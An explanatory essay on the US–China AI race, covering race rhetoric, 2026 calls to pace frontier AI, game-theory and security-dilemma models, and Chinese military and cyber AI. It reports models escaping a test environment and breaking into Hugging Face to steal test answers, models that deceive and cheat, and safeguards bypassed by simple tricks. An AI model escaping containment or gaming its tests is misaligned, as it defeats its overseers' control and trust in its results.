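# Must the United States Compete with China in AI? The Argument and the Evidence on China's Intentions

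## What is the dispute, and how did it arise?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and many American officials and technology executives say the two countries are in a race. They predict that China will not abandon its technological ambitions, whatever other countries do. They conclude that the US must compete, and must not rely on restraint, its own or anyone else's, to keep it safe.

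In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard accepts the prediction but doubts the recommendation. He grants that the US cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, but he finds the claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much, and for how long. Other critics think that China is not running the race Washington imagines, or that the two countries could agree to slow down together.

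### The technology in outline

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Developers train it by running huge quantities of text and other data through a program that adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, until the answers are good. Training requires compute, the computing power that comes mostly from specialised chips, and running the finished model takes more each time someone asks it a question. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, calls compute "the most important ingredient for developing frontier AI models" in an essay on where the United States and China might stand in 2028.

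Chips are physical goods, so governments can restrict their sale. The US and its allies use export controls to limit China's purchases of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Tarun Chhabra (2025), who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House before joining Anthropic, told the Senate that access to these chips and machines was "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

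Some AI capabilities can spread between countries without any transfer of hardware. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter it, and several leading Chinese companies release models this way. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy some of its abilities. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, as the Associated Press reported in *China rejects Anthropic CEO’s call to curb its AI development* (2026).

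### How the idea of a race took hold

American fears of losing an AI race to China began in 2017, according to Transformer's critical history *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That year China's State Council, or cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that ranked the contest equal to or above the space race. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal, he warned that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones if the US restricted work on technologies such as facial recognition. In 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the military.

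In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wrote that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans." It asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. According to a *WIRED* investigation that Transformer cites, much of the work on these controls goes back to a few officials who had overlapped at a Georgetown University think tank and in the White House science office. They included Chhabra and Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission.

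ChatGPT changed what officials thought the United States and China were competing for. Until then, discussion had mostly been about budgets, markets and weapons. Some senior people in the administration came to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do whatever a human mind can, was close and would arrive suddenly. They also thought that the country that built it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to let one state dominate all others. Two essays published in 2024 brought this view to a wide readership. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that a coalition of democracies scale up quickly while keeping key chips from its rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and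 power supply. This view made the case against slowing down much more urgent, because a race for a decisive strategic advantage has only one winner and might be settled in a few months, while a race for market share can go on for decades and have several winners.

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. On the same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that many Americans took as proof that China was close behind. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that R1 showed how competitive the race was and that Trump had been right to drop an order that "hamstrung American AI companies". The administration's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, opens by describing the US as in a race for "global dominance" in AI. It calls for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres,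 more government purchases of AI and pressure on the states not to pass their own AI laws.

The new government still spoke of a "race", but the meaning of the word had shifted again. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction. For Sacks, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". That is a goal of diffusion, the spread of a technology through economies rather than its invention. The two ideas of winning lead to different policies on chips. If the goal is AGI, the US should deny Chinese laboratories compute. Sacks, whose goal was worldwide adoption, argued for selling them American chips so that they would not learn to do without.

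### Who gained from it

Transformer's central charge is that technology companies promoted the race because they profited from it, and part of its evidence is the contracts they won. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was outspending the US on AI three to one. The day after Trump's inauguration, he ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* with the message "America Must Win the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. Palantir, whose chief executive Alex Karp made similar arguments, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Defense Department's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

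Companies also cited competition with China to argue against regulation. When California considered SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers to safety-test powerful models before release, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." A group that Meta funds ran advertisements on the same theme in 2025. OpenAI's submission to the AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times, and gives competition with it as a reason to build data centres faster and loosen copyright limits on training data. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would help China gain AI "superiority". Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after his essay came out. It invests mainly in energy, chips and data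 centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

Most of this shows that the companies profited from the argument, but not that they made it up or did not believe it. In 2017, however, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer retells, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his company would need billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the story "was just being used as a sales pitch." That is direct evidence of exaggeration, though it is only one official's judgement of one company, from years before the present models existed.

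Transformer concedes that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Some have also acted at a cost to themselves. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that have majority owners in China or other restricted regions, and Chhabra told senators that no other frontier developer had gone so far. The lost customers are some evidence of sincerity, but they are not conclusive, because Anthropic also gains if its Chinese competitors cannot buy chips. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the export controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology. The two companies have drawn opposite policies from the same race, each in line with its own business. This makes it hard to treat the race story as the invention of a single lobby, but it is also a reason not to take any company's word for what the race requires.

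A contractor with a product to sell may still describe Beijing's intentions correctly, so the speakers' motives do not settle whether they are right about China. China's plans, spending, models and conduct are better evidence for judging the prediction, and Transformer uses such evidence when it argues that Washington has misread China's priorities.

### The events of 2026

Alarm inside the American laboratories reopened the question. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Soon afterwards, on July 28, employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on launch day, according to Stan (2026), *1,134 AI staff ask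 the US for a way to pace AI*, and 1,171 later. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety.

The statement says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but does not ask any company to slow down now. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one, with a third party to support it.

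In the sentence most relevant to the dispute over China, the statement says that each company and each country "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration." The signatories thus accept much of what advocates of the race say about incentives. That pressure discourages a unilateral slowdown, in which the US or its companies slow AI development without a matching step by China. The signatories propose preparing for a coordinated slowdown, in which both countries slow under an agreement. This would need verification, a way for each side to check that the other is keeping its word. The statement says little about how this would work, and it neither names China nor specifies the tools. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like the laboratories to start designing such mechanisms themselves before the government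 gets involved.

By September some of the executives wanted to go further. On September 8 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused it and OpenAI, his former employer, of "gambling with our lives". Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. Elon Musk, Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay the same day. Mok (2026) reconstructs these events in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*.

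The old objection that slowing down would help China returned at once. Trump said on September 13 that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Leavy (2026) published a reply titled *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The suspicion of self-interest also returned, this time against the people who wanted to slow down. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed that everyone slow down.

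On September 14 China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls as "fear-mongering", in Xinhua's wording (*Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). Ten days later Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House, and the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and open a channel for reporting serious incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The administration did not change its approach at home. On September 29 it gathered the heads of the AI companies and, in Basu's summary, told them to press ahead and police themselves (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

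Two further essays appeared in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would include speed limits on AI development, but insisted that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called it imperative to keep building smarter AI and proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far it may surpass people. They did not specify where the first limit should be or, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, who would check compliance.

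## What exactly is the argument that the US must compete?

People who say that the US must compete with China in AI rarely spell out every step. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. China will keep developing more powerful AI whatever the United States does.
2. A Chinese lead would do grave harm to the US and the rest of the world.
3. By competing, the US can stay ahead.
4. Neither trust nor a treaty can secure restraint from China.

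If all four are true, the US should keep competing and should not count on anyone's restraint. The current US lead is the number of months the best Chinese models need to match what the best American models could already do.

China might ignore a unilateral American slowdown but still keep a treaty, since a treaty would give it something in return. The two cases are easy to confuse, and Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue, makes fun of people who do. The supporter of a pause keeps describing one in which the Chinese government takes part, and the opponent keeps replying that during "unilateral pauses" China "races ahead to the prize".

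The argument also needs an assumption that is not among the four premises, that racing is less dangerous than falling behind. Companies in a hurry may skimp on safety, and a frightened rival may act aggressively. Many advocates take it for granted that these dangers are the smaller ones.

### Who holds which version

*AI Race*, an article by Prasad and Welch for the newsletter ChinaTalk, responds to the open letter that asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It distinguishes definite from indefinite races. A definite race, such as a marathon or a contest to colonise the Moon, has a finish line and a permanent winner, and it hardly matters who is ahead halfway. In an indefinite race, which has no finish line, a competitor can make up any loss later but is vulnerable as soon as it falls behind. The article's example is the naval race between Britain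 and Germany before the First World War. If Britain built one battleship, Germany could build two, and neither ever gained a lead that the other could not close.

Prasad and Welch think AI is an indefinite race, and they give three reasons why the US must stay ahead throughout. First, if China built economically transformative AI before the US did, the gap between the two economies could widen exponentially. Second, large wars have tended to go to the side with the bigger industrial base. In the Second World War, for example, American car factories helped to make tanks and aircraft. Third, leaders who expect their position to get worse feel a now-or-never pressure that the historian Nick Mulder calls "temporal claustrophobia". If China caught up with the US and Xi Jinping did not expect this to last, he might attack Taiwan while he had the chance.

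Mulder's examples also support the opposite conclusion. Japan was weaker than the US in 1941, but its leaders attacked because they expected to become more dependent on the US the longer they waited. An American lead that grew every year could put Xi under the same pressure, a possibility Prasad and Welch do not consider. They advise the US to extend its lead "unless existential safety concerns regarding AI development become overwhelming". They wrote when GPT-4 was still the benchmark for other models. By September 2026, some heads of leading laboratories were worried enough about safety to ask for a slowdown, though they did not ask the US to give up its lead.

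Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, makes the case in more detail. Its premise is that the political system in which the strongest AI is built will shape the rules for how that AI is used. Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and powerful AI could remove that need. Anthropic also expects AI to change the military balance quickly, because a government can field a new capability within weeks and because AI speeds up research on chips, biotechnology and materials. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model released to selected partners in April 2026 that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to break further into critical American infrastructure.

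Anthropic also argues for a US lead on safety grounds. When Chinese and American laboratories are nearly level, companies in both countries feel pressure to release models sooner and test them less, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A comfortable lead would relieve that pressure. The company therefore wants the US to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening export controls, stopping distillation and promoting American AI abroad. It also supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but thinks they are most likely to succeed while the US has a large lead.

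The essay then imagines two versions of 2028. In one, the US has closed the loopholes, and China cannot match that year's American models until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies time to set the rules. In the other, the US has done nothing, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster at home and selling cheap, adequate systems to the rest of the world. Neither version includes a Chinese attempt to stop the US from pulling away or an American company losing control of its own model. The essay therefore compares a successful American lead with a failed one and says little about the possible downsides of a successful lead.

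Anthropic, like Prasad and Welch, denies that there is a finish line and describes "an ongoing contest for advantage". Yet it also expects an advantage to compound, because more compute allows more experiments, the experiments yield better algorithms, and the resulting models help to build their successors. A compounding lead is hard to reverse, which makes the contest look more like a race with a finish line. If leads do compound, even a temporary slowdown could put the US permanently behind, whereas the risk would be limited if the US could make up lost ground.

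Politicians have used much shorter versions. Trump said he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI, wins" (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). He also said that winning would help to deal with the technology's risks (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI in June (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September he said that if China won, "there is no day after tomorrow", and that if it pulled away "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Both men describe a race with a permanent winner, but neither explained in these remarks how a lead in AI would become permanent.

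House Speaker Mike Johnson emphasized how quickly the US could lose its position. He opposed a moratorium because "China will overlap us", and NPR quotes him as saying that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China." But he also wanted "some guardrails".

In a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of *The New York Times*, Vice President JD Vance said he did not know whether the US could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, because China might not pause too. In September 2026 he was more concerned with AI companies' motives. He said it felt "a little bit weird" that they were begging for regulation, and he compared their request to a Trojan horse (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*).

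None of these politicians has ruled out every kind of agreement with Beijing. In November Bessent said that the talks agreed in September would include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, but he did not commit to slowing development. Trump told CBS that he did not "mind guardrails" but did not want rules that would leave the US in "a deep second position" (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), also from ChinaTechNews). So they are willing to make agreements that slow neither side down, but they doubt that China would keep an agreement to slow down or that the US could safely make one.

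### What follows from the premises

The strictest conclusion is that the US should not slow down at all. The four premises are not enough to support it, because a country that is a year ahead could lose three months and still be ahead. Someone who rejects every slowdown must also argue that the lead is too small to give up any of it, that China would catch up faster than expected, or that extra time would not help.

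The administration has not strictly followed this conclusion. In June 2026 it banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for about two weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, told the heads of the laboratories to slow down if their unreleased models scared them, but to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected that they wanted rules that would hold back newer rivals and that they feared lawsuits. But if all the leading laboratories slowed down on his advice, the US would be slowing unilaterally, which it must not do if the argument is right.

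Amodei concludes instead that the US can slow down as long as it stays ahead. He fears a Chinese lead as much as the administration does, but he thinks companies in democracies could agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Under his plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company and check that it keeps its commitments, companies in democracies would coordinate their pace, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

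Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He argues that present models can act in the world, deceive and cheat, so researchers now have something to study, and even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. He distinguishes pacing from a complete stop. In December he said he would support a pause in frontier development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, as Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*.

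Many advocates also conclude that the US should deny China chips. This conclusion also assumes that compute decides who leads, as Chhabra told the Senate. Denying China chips does not settle how fast American companies should go, since they could use a larger lead to win sooner or, as Amodei prefers, to take more time on safety. Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown also asks Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as Stan (2026) noted in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The two requests are consistent, but combining them makes it harder to persuade Beijing to join a slowdown, because it would have to accept limits from the country that was trying to keep it behind.

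### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Game theory helps clarify the disagreement about restraint. Suppose the US and China must each choose whether to race or hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does best by racing while the other holds back, next best if both hold back, worse if both race, and worst if it alone holds back. Racing is the better choice whatever the other country does, so both race, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. Promises do not help, because each country would gain by breaking them.

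The stag hunt changes one item in this ranking. In Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story, hunters who work together can catch a stag, but any of them may run off after a passing hare and leave the others with nothing. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag and abandons the hunt only if he expects the others to. In the AI version, each country prefers mutual restraint even to racing alone, and races only out of fear that the other will. Both racing and both holding back are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on whether the countries trust each other.

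So the choice of game depends on how a government ranks winning alone against mutual restraint. Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI, wins" puts winning alone first. Someone who thinks the winner might lose control of the AI it had built would have good reason to put mutual restraint first. Even a prisoner's dilemma can allow cooperation if the two sides meet repeatedly and can see what the other has done, because each can punish cheating by racing again. Such cooperation is much more plausible in an indefinite race than in a definite one, where the side that cheats might win before the other could respond.

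A small calculation makes the role of trust precise. Assume, with the advocates, that China will race whenever the US does. Let S be the value to the US of mutual restraint, R the value of mutual racing, and L the value of holding back alone. Let p be the chance that China reciprocates American restraint. If the US races, it gets R. If it holds back, it gets S with probability p and L with probability 1 − p. Holding back is better when

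pS + (1 − p)L > R, which is the same as p > (R − L)/(S − L).

With S = 10, R = 2 and L = −10, the threshold is 12/20, or 0.6, so the US should hold back only if it thinks China is more likely than not to follow, and by some margin. If mutual racing is itself dangerous, so that R = −5, the threshold falls to 5/20, or 0.25. The values are invented, but they show how much each belief matters:

| Belief about the stakes | S | R | L | Hold back if p exceeds |
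|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 10 | 2 | −10 | 0.60 |
| Mutual racing is dangerous | 10 | −5 | −10 | 0.25 |
| A Chinese lead is a catastrophe | 10 | 2 | −100 | 0.93 |
| Both are catastrophes | 10 | −90 | −100 | 0.09 |
| The US can recover from a short slowdown | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0.20 |

Bessent's "no day after tomorrow" corresponds to a hugely negative L. Anyone who shares that belief and thinks a race is fairly safe will want to be nearly certain that China would reciprocate before holding back. Anyone who thinks a race could be almost as disastrous as a Chinese victory should hold back on much weaker evidence. If China would never reciprocate, p is zero and the US should race, unless racing is even worse than falling behind. The two sides often fail to address each other's arguments, partly because Vance's question in 2025 was about p, while the laboratories' warnings are mostly about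 R.

The calculation assumes that slowing down is a single choice the US cannot reverse. In practice, the US could slow a little, watch how China responds, and speed up again if needed. This would limit the loss if China kept racing, and the last row of the table shows how much less trust in China it would require.

### Why racers neglect safety

The value of mutual racing depends partly on how careful the racers are. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper in *AI & Society*. In their model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster with probability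 1 − s.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where e stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins safely when e is 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

If no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), up to the maximum of 1. With two teams, full enmity (e = 1), and skill and safety counting equally (μ = 1), each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. A third team raises the risk to two thirds. With two teams and half the enmity, both choose full safety and the risk disappears. Enmity raises the risk because cutting corners improves a team's chance of winning, and the more a team dreads losing, the more danger it will accept to improve that chance.

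The paper's most surprising result is that the race can become more dangerous when the teams know each other's capabilities. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead in capability divided by e, because any more caution would make it worthwhile for the runner-up to overtake by cutting corners. With full enmity, the safety level equals the lead. If the teams are equally capable, they take no precautions. In the example with two teams and full enmity, the average risk of disaster is two thirds, compared with one half when neither team knows where it stands.

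The model supports Anthropic's claim that a neck-and-neck race is bad for safety and that a lead leaves room for caution. But it also shows that, for any given lead, greater enmity reduces safety, because competitors take more risks when they believe a rival's victory would be a catastrophe. A government that persuades its laboratories that there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins therefore gives them a reason to take more risks, whether or not the warning is true.

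The model also shows why a national lead may not help. If OpenAI is a month behind Anthropic, a year's American lead over China gives Anthropic little room for caution. Amodei proposes that companies in democracies coordinate their pace to deal with this problem, which more export controls would not solve. But the model has only one winner and one round, its teams cannot negotiate, and safety work only slows them down. In practice, customers and governments may prefer safer AI, which could make safety a commercial advantage, as Amodei hopes.

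### The security dilemma

Racing states can also face a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and prompt it to respond in kind. Both may end up worse off, though neither wanted to attack. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the problem is worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

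AI that finds software flaws fits the second condition well. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote of the same model that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a "fully automatic Gatling gun". Anthropic argues that the Chinese Communist Party would have used such a model for attack. Officials in Beijing have no obvious reason to trust Americans with one any more than Anthropic trusts the Party.

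American statements of purpose do not reassure them either. In 2024 Amodei wrote that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and he hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Bauschard asks how China would react if the US obtained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. If China would build faster in response, then its effort depends partly on American conduct, and the premise that it will build "whatever the US does" is too simple. But China would not necessarily stop if the US did, because it might still want AI for economic growth, military power and control at home.

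The dilemma also assumes that both states mainly want to be safe. Jervis pointed out that the right policy towards a frightened state is the wrong one towards an ambitious state. Threats make a frightened government arm and restraint can calm it, but an ambitious government sees restraint as an opportunity. Prasad and Welch have an ambitious China in mind when they write of Xi's "revanchist impulses" towards Taiwan. The Effective Altruism Forum post *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that being authoritarian is "an internal characteristic of countries" and does not make a state a threat to others. This is a fair objection to inferring China's foreign policy from its censorship and surveillance, but it does not answer an argument based on Xi's aims towards Taiwan.

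### Does a race to superintelligence defeat itself?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the advocates' own assumptions to argue against a race to artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance on nearly all cognitive tasks. The case for such a race assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. For the advantage to be decisive, progress must be too fast for other states to catch up, and the AI must be able to defeat a nuclear deterrent. The paper accepts these assumptions for the sake of argument and identifies three dangers that follow from them.

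The first is war. A nuclear-armed rival that saw the US about to gain permanent dominance would have reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the project was complete, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons. Rivals that did not understand the stakes might not attack, but they would not be racing either. The US could try to keep the project secret, but the data centres would be so large that they would be hard to hide. Rivals might also hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be close, with no time to spare for safety. Chinese theft of the research would shrink the US lead, and preventing that theft would make an attack more tempting.

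The race also makes it more likely that the developer will lose control of its AI. AI that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat the state that built it. The rapid progress that would make the advantage decisive would leave little time to develop methods of control, and competition would draw money and people away from that work.

Katzke and Futerman argue that even if the US won and kept control of its AI, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans that the US had over China. That would make a coup much easier, so the project might end the liberal democracy it was meant to defend.

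Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. They infer that verification could be good enough even if it were far from perfect. They acknowledge that arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also expose military secrets. But they expect a superintelligence project to be easier to monitor than most weapons programmes, because it would need huge, visible data centres and would not yet be part of the wider economy.

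This argument applies most strongly to those who speak as though the race will have one permanent winner. It does not apply to every kind of competition. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that the US can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Nor does their objection apply to Sacks's goal of spreading American technology around the world, or to much of Prasad and Welch's case about economic growth.

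Governments may also rank the outcomes differently. If leaders in Beijing were confident that they could control superintelligence, they might prefer to build it alone. China would be playing a prisoner's dilemma while the US played a stag hunt, and American restraint would be a mistake unless the US could see what China was doing. The paper's optimism about such monitoring is now less justified, because the companies that might build superintelligence sell their models throughout the economy and use them in their own research. Inspectors could find it hard to separate a forbidden project from ordinary business. Katzke and Futerman concede that controlling development would be harder if algorithms improved enough to make huge data centres unnecessary, or if developers could spread training over many sites.

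Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the danger of attack might prevent a race. Schmidt and Wang had been among the most prominent Americans warning about Chinese AI, yet they opposed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They said that any state seeking a monopoly on it would invite sabotage by its rivals, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They called this stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction" and compared it to nuclear deterrence. They still wanted the US to compete, for example by making more of its own chips. The stand-off would work only if each side could detect a bid for dominance in time and sabotage it without starting a wider war. Faster progress in AI makes timely detection harder.

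Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a rational government would race. The US thinks that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control. If it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which the US considers just as bad. On these numbers, the US should build. But the example leaves out war and the abuse of power at home. The US should hold back if these added more than 10 percentage points to the risk of building, or if an agreement could cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 per cent.

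## What would change if China led in AI?

In their example, Katzke and Futerman treat a Chinese superintelligence as no better than an AI that nobody controls. A Chinese lead could also be much milder. Bauschard points out that one country might have the best model for mathematics while the other uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals.

Advocates of competition mostly fear military defeat, cyberattack, repression and dependence on Chinese systems. China is already active in all four areas with models that trail the American ones, so the question for each is what a lead would add.

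### Military power

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes much of what it wants to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA issued in 2023 and 2024. Many are for systems aimed at American strengths. The PLA wants software that can detect submarines in sonar data, track ships across several kinds of sensor and calculate satellite orbits. One request is for a system to control more than 80 airborne craft at once over more than 200 miles. Others are for software to help commanders make decisions, which the PLA values partly because it doubts its officers' judgement.

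Most of the budgets were small and the deadlines short, often three to six months, so Probasco and colleagues think the PLA was largely experimenting. They found no requests for major weapons systems, though they saw only unclassified documents. They cannot tell which projects produced anything that worked.

Contracts did follow, and CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, from the same Georgetown University centre, covers 2,857 award notices from those two years, with 1,560 different winners. State-owned companies and research institutes with long ties to the PLA were still the leading winners. More recent notices specify commercial models by name. In July 2026 the PLA requested DeepSeek for a cyber range, a network on which personnel practise, and wanted it to support "intelligent attack", according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills*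 (2026). The congressional investigators who found the notice did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Chinese military researchers have also trained their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to Baptista's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026), which draws on a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents.

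The Pentagon was not very impressed by the Chinese military AI it had seen by the end of 2024. Its report *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) describes the AI features on show at the 2024 Zhuhai air show as either "aspirational" or "modest". Unmanned systems in development generally still needed people to programme fixed targets in advance or fly them remotely. AI has improved a great deal since then, so this is weak evidence about the PLA's capabilities in late 2026.

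Better technology may not make the PLA fight much better. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), in *Peace Disease*, describe a military in which commanders share authority with political commissars and corrupt officers falsify training certificates and maintenance records. They also expect it to struggle to hit targets it has not planned for. AI could help it hit those targets, but software that relies on false maintenance records will produce bad recommendations.

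Amodei's prediction goes well beyond this evidence. In a passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei writes that Chinese projects with a lead could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard correctly replies that drones also require minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines. But China is already good at making drones, and a lead in AI models would add to that industrial strength. The Chinese company DJI sold so many drones in the US that police forces, farmers and power companies came to depend on them.

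Probasco and colleagues warn that the American lead in models does not guarantee that the US military will use AI better than the PLA. By the same reasoning, a Chinese lead in models would not guarantee the PLA an advantage in using AI.

### Cyberattack

A lead in AI models probably matters most for cyberattacks, because an attacker doesn't need to manufacture anything. A software flaw is useful to a hacker until someone fixes it. Whoever first has a model that can find flaws in bulk can choose whether to fix or exploit them.

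Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to defenders so that they could fix critical software, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in it, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Five months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, could also build complete attacks on its own. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time.

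Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but other testers also rate Zhipu's model highly. The US government's AI testing centre called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The security firm Irregular found that it could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, though it trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry puts the gap for open-weight models at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

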